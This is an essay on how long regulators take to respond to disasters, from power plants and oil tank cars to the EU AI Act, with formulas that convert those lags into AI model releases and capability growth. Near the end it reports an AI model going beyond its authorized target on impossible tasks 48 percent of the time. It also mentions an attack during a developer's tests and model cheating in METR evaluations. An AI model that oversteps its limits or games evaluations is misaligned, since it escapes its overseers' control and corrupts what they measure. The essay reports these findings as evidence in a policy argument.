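The Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, which dates from the 1970s, requires new power plants to install costly pollution controls. Existing plants are exempt unless they make a major modification that increases their emissions. Supporters expected the air to improve as utilities retired old plants and built cleaner ones.

Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue tested the effect on utilities from 1969 to 1983. Their 1993 study, as Stavins summarizes it, found that environmental regulation had increased the age of plants by more than 22 percent, but it mostly found no significant effect of plant age on emissions. This is possibly because new coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so older plants were not necessarily dirtier. An earlier study using different data had concluded that the delay in replacing plants did harm the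 environment. The prediction that owners keep old plants longer therefore has better support than the prediction that pollution rises as a result.

The modification test also gave companies a reason not to improve old plants, because doing so could lose them their exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that this risk reduced investment in old coal plants, but no discernible effect on their operation. The George W. Bush administration tried to encourage upgrades by loosening the test. Nash and Revesz argue that this encouraged some useful modernization but discouraged some that companies would have done anyway.

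A fixed end date weakens the incentive to keep old equipment, because owners gain little by paying to extend a tanker's life past the day it must leave service. In this respect, the tanker schedule is better designed than the drug law's permanent grandfather clause.

### Crude oil tank cars after Lac-Mégantic

On July 6, 2013, an unattended train carrying 72 cars of crude oil rolled away and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosion killed 47 people and damaged 40 buildings, according to Mineral Law Blog's *Train Explosion Drives Federal Railroad Administration to Issue New Regulations*.

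The US Federal Railroad Administration issued its *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Attendance and Securement* (2013) on August 2, 27 days after the disaster. The order barred railroads from leaving trains with certain hazardous cargoes unattended outside a yard or terminal unless the agency had approved a plan for securing the trains. Railroads had until September 1 to comply, according to Safety+Health's *FRA issues emergency order on unattended hazmat trains*.

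The oil at Lac-Mégantic had been classified as less hazardous than it was. In February 2014 the Department of Transportation also ordered shippers to test and classify crude oil properly. In May it required railroads to tell state emergency officials about trains carrying at least a million gallons of crude from the Bakken oil field. In April 2015 the Federal Railroad Administration limited certain trains to 40 miles per hour in major urban areas.

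None of these orders required a stronger tank car. The usual model, the DOT-111, was easy to puncture. The NTSB had asked for a tougher design after a derailment at Cherry Valley, Illinois, killed one person in 2009. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which was responsible for the rules on tank car design, proposed a new standard in August 2014.

PHMSA's *Enhanced Tank Car Standards and Operational Controls for High-Hazard Flammable Trains* (2015) became final on May 8, 2015, 22 months after the disaster. It covered trains with at least 20 loaded cars of flammable liquid in a row, or at least 35 in total. Cars built for these trains after October 1, 2015, called DOT-117s, needed thicker steel, full-height end shields and better-protected valves.

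PHMSA had proposed to hold existing cars to the same standard as new ones within five years. The final rule gave owners up to ten years, partly because workshops could not retrofit the fleet any faster, and let retrofitted cars keep their thinner steel. Cost was a serious issue, because PHMSA estimated that retrofits and early retirements would cost $1.75 billion over 20 years, slightly more than its highest estimate of their benefits. It estimated that the stricter design for new cars would cost $35 million and bring benefits of $24 million to $97 million.

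Congress revised the schedule in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, which became law on December 4, 2015. PHMSA's *FAST Act Requirements for Flammable Liquids and Rail Tank Cars* (2016) added the new dates to the regulations in August 2016. The act extended the phase-out to flammable liquids carried outside the large trains PHMSA had targeted, but let some old cars run until 2029, four years after the final deadline in PHMSA's original schedule. The table gives the dates for DOT-111s and for the CPC-1232, a somewhat stronger design the industry adopted voluntarily in 2011.

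| Cargo | DOT-111 | CPC-1232 without insulating jacket | CPC-1232 with jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | January 1, 2018, or March 1 with jacket | April 1, 2020 | May 1, 2025 |
| Ethanol | May 1, 2023 | July 1, 2023 | May 1, 2025 |
| Other liquids, highest hazard group | May 1, 2025 | May 1, 2025 | May 1, 2025 |
| Other flammable liquids | May 1, 2029 | May 1, 2029 | May 1, 2029 |

The lag to full compliance is therefore almost 15 years and ten months, and 88 percent of it comes after the 2015 rule. The schedule dealt with crude oil first, and owners have kept to it. By 2024, 73 percent of the tank cars carrying flammable liquids were new or retrofitted DOT-117s, according to *Progress Toward Safer Rail Tank Cars Transporting Flammable Liquids* (2025), a Bureau of Transportation Statistics report. About 2,000 old cars still carried ethanol in 2023, the year of their deadlines, but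 no cars of those models did in 2024. Falling demand helped with crude oil, since the number of cars carrying it dropped by two thirds between 2019 and 2024.

Workshop capacity is now a weaker reason for waiting. The Bureau counted 17,585 cars still to replace, so about 3,500 new or retrofitted cars are needed each year. The workshops that answered its survey expected to deliver 4,436 in 2025. Some of those cars may expand the fleet instead of replacing old ones, but the figures suggest an earlier final date might have been feasible.

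The old cars also remained a hazard. On July 5, 2024, eleven years after Lac-Mégantic, a train derailed at Bordulac, North Dakota, and DOT-111s released hazardous material. Burning methanol heated other cars until they leaked poisonous ammonia, although nobody was hurt. In *North Dakota Derailment and Hazardous Materials Release Prompts Renewed Call* (2026), the NTSB again asked for a faster phase-out and concluded that retrofitted cars were not as safe as new ones. The second concession to owners will therefore still affect safety after 2029.

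A phase-in also gives a later administration time to remove a requirement before it starts. The 2015 rule would have required some of the largest trains to use electronically controlled brakes from 2021. PHMSA's *Removal of Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Brake System Requirements* (2018) repealed that requirement more than two years before the first deadline.

### The EU AI Act

Each tank car has its own identification number, and an industry database records what it carries, so regulators can define the existing stock and count it. With AI, the existing stock could mean a model, the products that companies have built on it, or every copy of its weights.

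The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, has separate transition rules for models and products. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, began on August 2, 2025. Article 111 gives developers of models on the market before that date until August 2, 2027 to comply.

"High-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have a more generous exemption. Those already on the market when the high-risk duties begin generally have to comply only after a significant change in their design, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply either way. Systems that generate images, audio, video or text have the shortest transition. Those on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to meet the act's marking requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*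 (2026).

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most systems. In July the EU postponed them through a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, they start on August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), four years after the act entered into force.

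The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains that the EU wanted technical standards, guidance and national authorities to be ready before enforcement began. This is a reasonable ground for delay. American airlines had trouble when they tried to design pilot programs before the FAA had decided what to require. But the postponement also rewards companies that did not prepare, and it probably increases the number of exempt systems, because companies have longer to put them on the market before the duties begin.

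The act's test for a significant design change resembles the modification test for power plants. A company could postpone a useful redesign to keep its exemption. Software companies may find it harder to keep postponing changes because customers expect frequent improvements, but the test gives them a reason to argue that each update is minor.

### Short product lives and open weights

Stavins expects grandfathering to do the most harm when equipment lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. Developers replace AI models far sooner than utilities replace power plants. Newer models are also generally more capable, which can make them more dangerous, whereas a new tanker is usually safer than an old one. Exempting only older, weaker models may therefore leave little of the risk unregulated.

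That argument works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and eventually switches it off. A model withdrawn before August 2027 never has to meet the AI Act's general-purpose duties, but once withdrawn it can do little harm. Even such a developer may keep using a model after replacing it. The restored Fable 5, for example, passed some blocked questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which became part of the newer product.

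The argument fails for open weights, which anyone can download and keep. In Stavins' model, old machines are eventually retired because maintenance becomes too expensive, but a file of weights does not wear out. People stop using it only when they find something better or cheaper, and some may prefer an old copy because it lacks the safeguards that a new law requires. A stricter rule for new AI models could then prolong the use of old ones, as the Clean Air Act did with old power plants.

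A retirement date would not solve this, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A government could still stop companies from selling services based on an old model, much as American ports could turn away an old tanker.

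## Why some responses were faster than others

In the fastest cases, federal agencies issued a binding order within two days of the disaster, while the first new federal requirement after Bhopal took almost two years. The table ranks the cases by the time from disaster to first order and gives all four lags in completed years and months. If a disaster led to several rules, the table names the one counted.

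| Trigger | First order | Enactment | Final rule | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | 2 days | 1 year 10 months | 5 years 2 months (Volcker rule) | Up to 13 years 10 months |
| Washington midair collision, 2025 | 2 days | None yet | 11 months (one airport) | 11 months, at that airport |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | 9 days | 2 years 1 month | 5 years 5 months (manufacturers' safety systems) | 4 months (grounding of unmodified planes) |
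| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | 27 days | 2 years 4 months | 1 year 10 months (tank cars) | 15 years 9 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 38 days | None | 2 years 4 months (drilling safety) | More than 6 years (well control) |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 40 days | None | 1 year 4 months (emergency planning) | 10 years 9 months (Action Plan, as projected) |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | 10 months, by statute | 10 months | 1 year 6 months (manufacturing and applications) | Unfinished after almost 65 years |
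| Fukushima, 2011 | 1 year | None | 8 years 4 months | About 8 years |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 1 year 4 months, by statute | 1 year 4 months | 7 years 4 months (operating rules) | 25 years 9 months (double hulls) |
| Colgan Air 3407, 2009 | 1 year 5 months, by statute | 1 year 5 months | 4 years 9 months (crew training) | 10 years 1 month |
| Bhopal, 1984 | 1 year 10 months, by statute | 1 year 10 months | 7 years 2 months (OSHA standard) | 12 years 5 months |
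| Hugging Face, 2026 | None by December 4 | None | None | None |

### Five explanations

Whether an agency already had the authority to act explains most of the differences in the first column. In the six fastest cases an agency used a power it already held, while in four of the slower ones companies had no new duty until the president signed a statute. Three Mile Island fits this pattern best, because the NRC could act through each reactor's license and never needed Congress. Colgan is the weakest fit, because the FAA could regulate pilot training without a new law and had proposed to do so a month before the crash, but relied on voluntary measures until Congress acted. The FAA had no defective plane to ground and instead needed thousands of pilots to be retrained. Existing authority explains little about the later columns. After Fukushima, the NRC took more than eight years to finish its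 permanent rule, even though it already had the authority to issue one.

A bill already in Congress can speed up enactment after a disaster, but only if the disaster resolves the dispute that was delaying the bill. Thalidomide is the clearest example, since Kefauver's bill was ready to amend and resistance to it collapsed within weeks. Exxon Valdez is the weakest. Congress had been working on oil spill liability since 1975 and still took 512 days to pass a law after the spill, almost as long as it took to pass the Colgan reforms. The spill made a law likely but did not settle whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are now divided over a similar question.

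Statutory deadlines work best when missing them has a consequence that somebody wants to avoid. The clearest case is the FAA's rule on first officers after the Colgan crash, which the agency finished less than three weeks before a stricter requirement would have taken effect. Missing the deadline for the mentoring rule had no such consequence, and the agency finished it six and a half years late. Both rules came under one act, so the agency, the industry and the Congress were the same, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of two disasters. The Volcker rule fits the pattern worst, because the agencies missed their deadline by more than two years even though the ban was due to take effect with or without a rule. The Fed also gave banks extra time to comply.

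The effect of a deadline may also depend on who is in power. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of agency rulemaking from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when the rules also had a statutory deadline. Republicans won the House four months after Obama signed Dodd–Frank, so most of its deadlines fell under divided government.

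Agreement on the technical remedy seems to help governments write rules quickly. The IMO took three years to adopt its first double-hull schedule after Exxon Valdez, but just over one year to tighten it after the Prestige, when double hulls were already familiar. The response to Lac-Mégantic fits this pattern least well. The NTSB had asked for stronger tank cars before the disaster, and the industry had already adopted a somewhat better design, but the last old cars can run until 2029. Despite agreement that the old cars were weak, replacing or rebuilding them still required money and workshops. Congress also does not always wait for agreement. It required double hulls before it had the results of the study comparing them with other designs.

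Repeated disasters can restart stalled work on a rule. Bhopal is the best example, because OSHA went almost five years after it without proposing a process safety rule, then proposed one within nine months of the Phillips explosion. The explanation fits combustible dust least well, since repeated explosions had still not produced an OSHA standard by 2012. The table omits combustible dust because no rule followed.

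Seven main cases cannot show which of these explanations matters most. Even without counting party control, there are five factors that can each be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, at least 25 of them unobserved. The factors also tend to occur together. In 1962, for example, Congress had a bill and the FDA had unused powers over drug trials, and there is no way to tell how quickly the rules would have come without one of them. Hindsight is another problem, because it is easy to decide that a remedy was "agreed" once the rule has come quickly. The historical cases also all ended in binding requirements, so they are not a representative sample of disasters. Larger samples avoid some of these problems, but they measure something narrower than the speed of a response.

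### How Congress voted after five environmental disasters

The economist Matthew Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested whether disasters made members of Congress more likely to vote for risk legislation. He used House votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002, chosen by the League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group that also decides which side of each vote is pro-environment. Fifteen of the votes came soon after Love Canal (a chemical waste dump in New York that became a national scandal in 1978), Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez. Kahn compared each member's votes on those fifteen with the same member's other environmental votes in the same year:

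```
P(pro-environment vote) = member effect + year effect
                          + B × (1 if the vote followed a disaster, otherwise 0)
                          + other factors
```

Kahn estimated that members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster votes. If disasters had made members more willing to regulate, they would have been more likely to take that side.

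Kahn's explanation is that disasters encourage committed environmentalists to propose more ambitious bills, which moderates then reject. The sponsors' records support this. On average, sponsors of disaster legislation had taken the pro-environment side in 73 percent of their votes, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn took the sponsor's record into account, using votes up to 1998, the remaining effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

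The study is weak evidence that disasters make laws less likely. In a UCLA release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), Kahn himself cautions that the disasters did not reduce regulation. The four Exxon Valdez votes in the sample were on disputed amendments, mostly about state laws and shipowners' liability, and the pro-environment side won three of them. The sample leaves out the final vote on the bill, which the House passed by 375 to 5. The estimate therefore describes how members voted on disputed parts of a bill that nearly all of them later supported.

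Some of the results for individual disasters also rest on very few votes. Members were about 15 points more likely to take the pro-environment side after Love Canal and 27 points less likely after Chernobyl, but the result for Bhopal comes from a single vote. In December 1985, the amendment that created the Toxics Release Inventory passed by 212 to 211. Almost anything could have decided a vote that close, including the release at Institute four months earlier.

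Kahn's counts of public attention fit the explanation based on repeated events. New York Times coverage of each disaster fell to nothing within three years. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings during the Congress sitting when it happened, but three times during the Congress of 1987 and 1988. If a regulator takes five years to propose a rule, most of this attention will usually have gone by then, unless there is another accident.

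### Scandals and regulation in 26 countries

Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, collected 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They found the scandals mainly in leading newspapers, and the regulations in official records and histories. The sample covers accounting fraud, investment schemes, bribery and similar misconduct, along with rules on financial reporting and investor protection. It excludes general financial crises, so it is more relevant to Sarbanes–Oxley than to Dodd–Frank.

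For each country, the researchers tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped predict new regulation, after allowing for the country's own recent regulation. They then tested the reverse, whether regulation helped predict scandals. This method, called a Granger causality test, can show which event tends to come first, but it cannot rule out a third factor that causes both.

Scandals predicted later regulation, but regulation also predicted later scandals. The first relationship was statistically significant in 14 of the 26 countries and the second in 15. Companies may have moved their misconduct into areas the new rules did not cover, or governments may have failed to enforce the rules. More favorably, a new rule may make it easier to recognize misconduct that was already happening. Similarly, in the thalidomide case, nobody could count the ineffective drugs on the American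 market until the law defined the evidence needed to show that a drug worked.

Scandals predicted regulation only from 1946 to the early 1970s, and regulation stopped predicting scandals after 1970. Hail and colleagues suggest that both had become so frequent by then that the test could no longer separate them. Thalidomide is the only case in the table from the period in which the study found that scandals predicted regulation. The study's annual data also cannot distinguish a government that acts in three weeks from one that acts in ten months.

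### Has American rulemaking slowed?

Regulators issued a final rule 18 months after thalidomide and more than seven years after Bhopal. Many legal scholars would expect such a difference, because they argue that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that rulemaking has "ossified", becoming too slow and expensive for agencies to do their jobs.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this claim against 2,718 rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. It measured the time from each proposal to its final rule and compared proposals made before 1976 with later ones.

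| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within about 200 days | 80% | 40% |
| Finished within one year | 90% | 65% |
| Time for 90% to be finished | About 1 year | About 2 years |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |

Rulemaking had slowed, but the department issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period, and fewer than 1 percent of its rules took five years or more. The extra time may also have had some benefit. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 to 4,014 words, partly because the agency had begun to answer public comments properly. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was relatively weak. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, an earlier study of all federal agencies that wrote rules between 1983 and 2006, reached a similar conclusion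 and suggested that procedural requirements might speed up rules at first.

In 1968 an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, and Congress passed a mine safety law the following year. According to the Interior data, the Bureau of Mines had typically proposed three or four rules a year, but it proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971, so an agency that receives a new mandate can evidently produce rules quickly.

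Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected that the count started too late. Agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal, because courts may reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. In a study of 90 EPA rules that he cited, the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and one and a half years afterward. He also objected that most of Interior's rules were routine, while ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes. He thought 1976 was the wrong dividing line because courts had begun adding requirements in the 1960s.

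The OSHA standard after Bhopal supports his first objection. OSHA took more than five and a half years after the disaster to propose a rule, then another 19 months to issue the final version. A study that measured from the proposal would miss over three quarters of that lag.

Pierce goes too far, however, in suggesting that most of Interior's rules really took six to eight years. He gets this figure by applying the EPA's ratio to Interior, although he says routine rules are not ossified. He also acknowledges that nobody had systematically studied rules with large economic stakes, and such a study could settle the disagreement.

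Rulemaking did not slow steadily across these cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its emergency planning rule in 1980, about eight months after proposing it, when rulemaking had supposedly already slowed. The agency and the difficulty of the subject seem to affect speed at least as much as the decade does.

### Is speed a fault?

Some critics think that governments regulate too quickly after a crisis. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that legislators feel compelled to "do something" before anyone understands what went wrong. Since they have no time to design a remedy, they adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared for other problems. The resulting law is likely to contain mistakes, which the American system makes hard to correct. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*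 presents this pattern as an "Iron Law" of major American financial regulation.

Her main example is Sarbanes–Oxley. She argues that research gave little support to its requirements for independent audit committees, limits on auditors' other services and certified internal controls. Reformers had been promoting these measures for some time. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the auditor's check on internal controls. She thinks handing the details to agencies does not solve the problem, because legislators can take credit for acting and blame the agency if the rules fail.

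Romano proposes adding sunset clauses to crisis laws and the regulations under them, so that they expire on a set date unless the government renews them. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains that the expiry would come with an automatic review. Romano would also let regulators grant exemptions and encourage small experiments, to provide evidence for the review.

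The law professor John Coffee takes the opposite view in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), arguing that financial reform can pass only in the short period after a crash and that opponents then weaken it over time. If he is right, a Congress that waits for better information will usually pass no reform at all, and a sunset clause will let a law expire without its opponents having to repeal it.

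Romano's account of crisis laws as ready-made remedies fits many of the cases. Congress responded to demands for action after thalidomide by requiring that drugs work, and after Colgan it took the 1,500-hour figure from an existing certificate. But ready-made remedies are not always bad. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide's dangers, yet the FDA's review later found that nearly 40 percent of the older products did not work. The double-hull requirement also held up reasonably well. The 1,500-hour requirement supports Romano's argument better, since the FAA could not identify any accident it would have prevented, and it is still in force.

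Her claim that crisis laws are hard to undo fits the evidence less well. Congress weakened Dodd–Frank within eight years, and the EPA repealed several of its chemical accident requirements before companies had to meet them. Banking agencies never finished the rule on bonuses. These examples support Coffee, who would expect the pressure for reform to fade long before the work is done. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the idea that financial laws mostly come from crises, but it also finds that the coalitions behind them are rarely durable, which is a related reason to expect the laws to weaken.

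Coffee's argument has exceptions too. The tanker schedule survived for more than 24 years after Bush signed it, probably because Congress had written the dates into the statute and the owners needed another vote to change them. Reform can also pass without a recent disaster, as the New York and Illinois laws on frontier models did. On the whole, the cases support Coffee's account of what happens to rules that agencies have yet to write, and Romano's account of specific numbers set by statute.

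A sunset clause would also have to allow for the long phase-ins in the table. If each law had expired after five years, the Oil Pollution Act would have come up for renewal in August 1995, the first year any old tanker had to retire. Dodd–Frank would have expired on July 21, 2015, the day banks generally had to start complying with the Volcker rule. Congress would have had to judge both requirements with almost no experience of how they worked. Starting the five years at the main compliance date would give reviewers some evidence to study, but it would leave a mistaken rule in force for longer.

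## Regulatory lags measured in AI releases and capability growth

The American tanker fleet changed little in the 512 days between the Exxon Valdez spill and the Oil Pollution Act, because a tanker stays in service for decades. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so an AI law that took equally long would meet a different set of products. Two formulas convert a lag into releases or into growth:

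```
releases during the lag  =  L / r
growth during the lag    =  2^(L / d)
```

A regulatory lag of L days spans L/r releases, where r is the average number of days between releases. Over the same lag, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d), where d is the doubling time, in days, of whatever measure of capability is in use. A lag as long as the doubling time gives a growth factor of two, and a lag twice as long gives four. Both formulas hold only while r and d stay constant.

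### How often a new model appears

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, on November 17 (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November 17, so its two upgrades took at most 161 days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, according to 9to5Google, and by November 26 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, was reporting very positive feedback on another model, Gemini Neon. A single company seems to release a new flagship about every 75 to 80 days, though this estimate rests on very few intervals.

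Counting across companies gives a shorter interval. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the top position changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and was held for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held it for about a year.

The interval between releases is much longer if only whole-number generations count. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 13 months before GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the 512 days after the Exxon Valdez spill would have covered little more than one new generation.

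### How fast the time horizon doubles

Most estimates of d come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed rating a model by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

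```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

50% horizon = 2^(a / b)
80% horizon = 2^((a − ln 4) / b)
```

Here t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each model. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. When METR published another update on November 20, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the original plot's doubling time as four months.

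Epoch's index implies a similar doubling time. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon among the models METR tested. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch measures growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Those rates imply doubling times of 130 and 111 days. Because the five-point conversion comes from METR's own data, these figures do not independently support METR's trend, but they make 120 days a reasonable middle estimate.

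### Three lags converted

The table applies both formulas to the 87 days from the Washington Post's thalidomide story to the Drug Amendments, the 512 days after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the 674 days from Lehman's bankruptcy to Dodd–Frank. The release columns use intervals of 49 and 75 days.

| Lag | Changes of leading model | New flagships from one company | Growth if d = 89 days | Growth if d = 120 days | Growth if d = 207 days |
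|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 512 days | 10.4 | 6.8 | 54 times | 19 times | 5.6 times |
| 674 days | 13.8 | 9.0 | 190 times | 49 times | 9.6 times |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters for the shortest lag, but it changes the answer twentyfold for the longest. Over long lags, even small errors in d matter because d is in the exponent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. An error of 10 percent either way in a 120-day doubling time would still put the factor for 674 days anywhere from 34 to 76.

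The 141 days from Hugging Face's disclosure to December 4 are long enough for the leading model to change about three times and for a capability measure that doubles every 120 days to grow by a factor of 2.3. The wait before the FRONTIER Act's main duties could begin would be about 17 months, roughly as long as the lag after the Exxon Valdez spill.

OSHA published its process safety standard 2,639 days after Bhopal. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every 120 days, it would grow by a factor of about 4.2 million over that period. METR estimated this length at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Multiplying that by 4.2 million gives about 50 million hours, or 25,000 years of full-time work for one person.

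This result is meaningless, because nobody could time a person on such a task or check whether a model had done it properly. METR's January set included 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The calculation also extends the trend about as far into the future as the whole record goes back, although the growth depends on supplies of chips, electricity and money that cannot keep expanding at the same rate. Changing the doubling time from 207 to 89 days raises the growth factor from about 6,900 to more than 800 million. The growth formula is informative for lags of a few months, but it is doubtful for lags of two years and useless for lags of seven years.

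### The pacing problem

The worry behind these conversions predates modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant and his coeditors called the widening gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down. Evidence on American rulemaking only partly supports the claim of a slowdown.

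Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an early update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. Within a year, the best AI score on one very difficult set of expert questions had risen from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. If an annual expert report cannot keep up with the technology, a law that takes 17 months to pass is likely to fall further behind.

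If Congress responded to a disaster with a law written around the models that caused it, few people would still be using those models when the law took effect, and their replacements would be far more capable. This assumes that models able to complete longer tasks are more dangerous, that the trend toward longer tasks continues, and that companies keep releasing new models during the crisis.

### Task length is a poor measure of danger

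A model that can handle tasks 19 times as long is not 19 times as dangerous. METR's original tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can grade. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks involve no other agents and that mistakes seldom carry a penalty, whereas someone attacking a real network faces defenders and may get only one attempt. METR's November update added tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

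The same proportional increase in time horizon can be easier or harder for a model to achieve, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

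A model's behavior matters as well as its capabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. On this measure, the more capable model was safer. But the test was OpenAI's own, and the company soon abandoned its planned release of the next version over safety concerns.

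Time horizons are still relevant to danger. A serious cyberattack takes many steps, and a model that loses track after ten minutes of work is unlikely to finish one. The danger may rise suddenly once a model can complete all the steps, and a smooth growth factor cannot show that jump.

Some harms depend more on how many people use AI than on what the best model can do. Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than the time horizon has grown. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double. Slow adoption gives regulators more time to deal with problems such as biased hiring software, but not with an attack during a developer's own tests, like the one on Hugging Face.

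### The trend may speed up or slow down

The measurements are already weakest for the most capable models. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, so Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artifact. At a doubling time of 120 days, the two ends of that range are about 15 months of growth apart. In June, METR (2026) said that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks, but they acknowledged in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

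Companies' records of real work provide another check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. A curve of METR's type drawn through each month's two figures gives the following rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
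|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points are very few for a curve, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, the difference is large. Over the 512-day lag, task horizons would grow about tenfold if they doubled every five months, but less than twofold if they doubled every 19 months. Naam also puts OpenAI's 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes. METR's benchmark gave four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate both the length of tasks AI can handle and how fast it is improving.

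He is right about work that has to be reliable, because a company cannot hand over a job to an agent that fails half the time. An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, so the faster-growing 50 percent horizon is more relevant to misuse.

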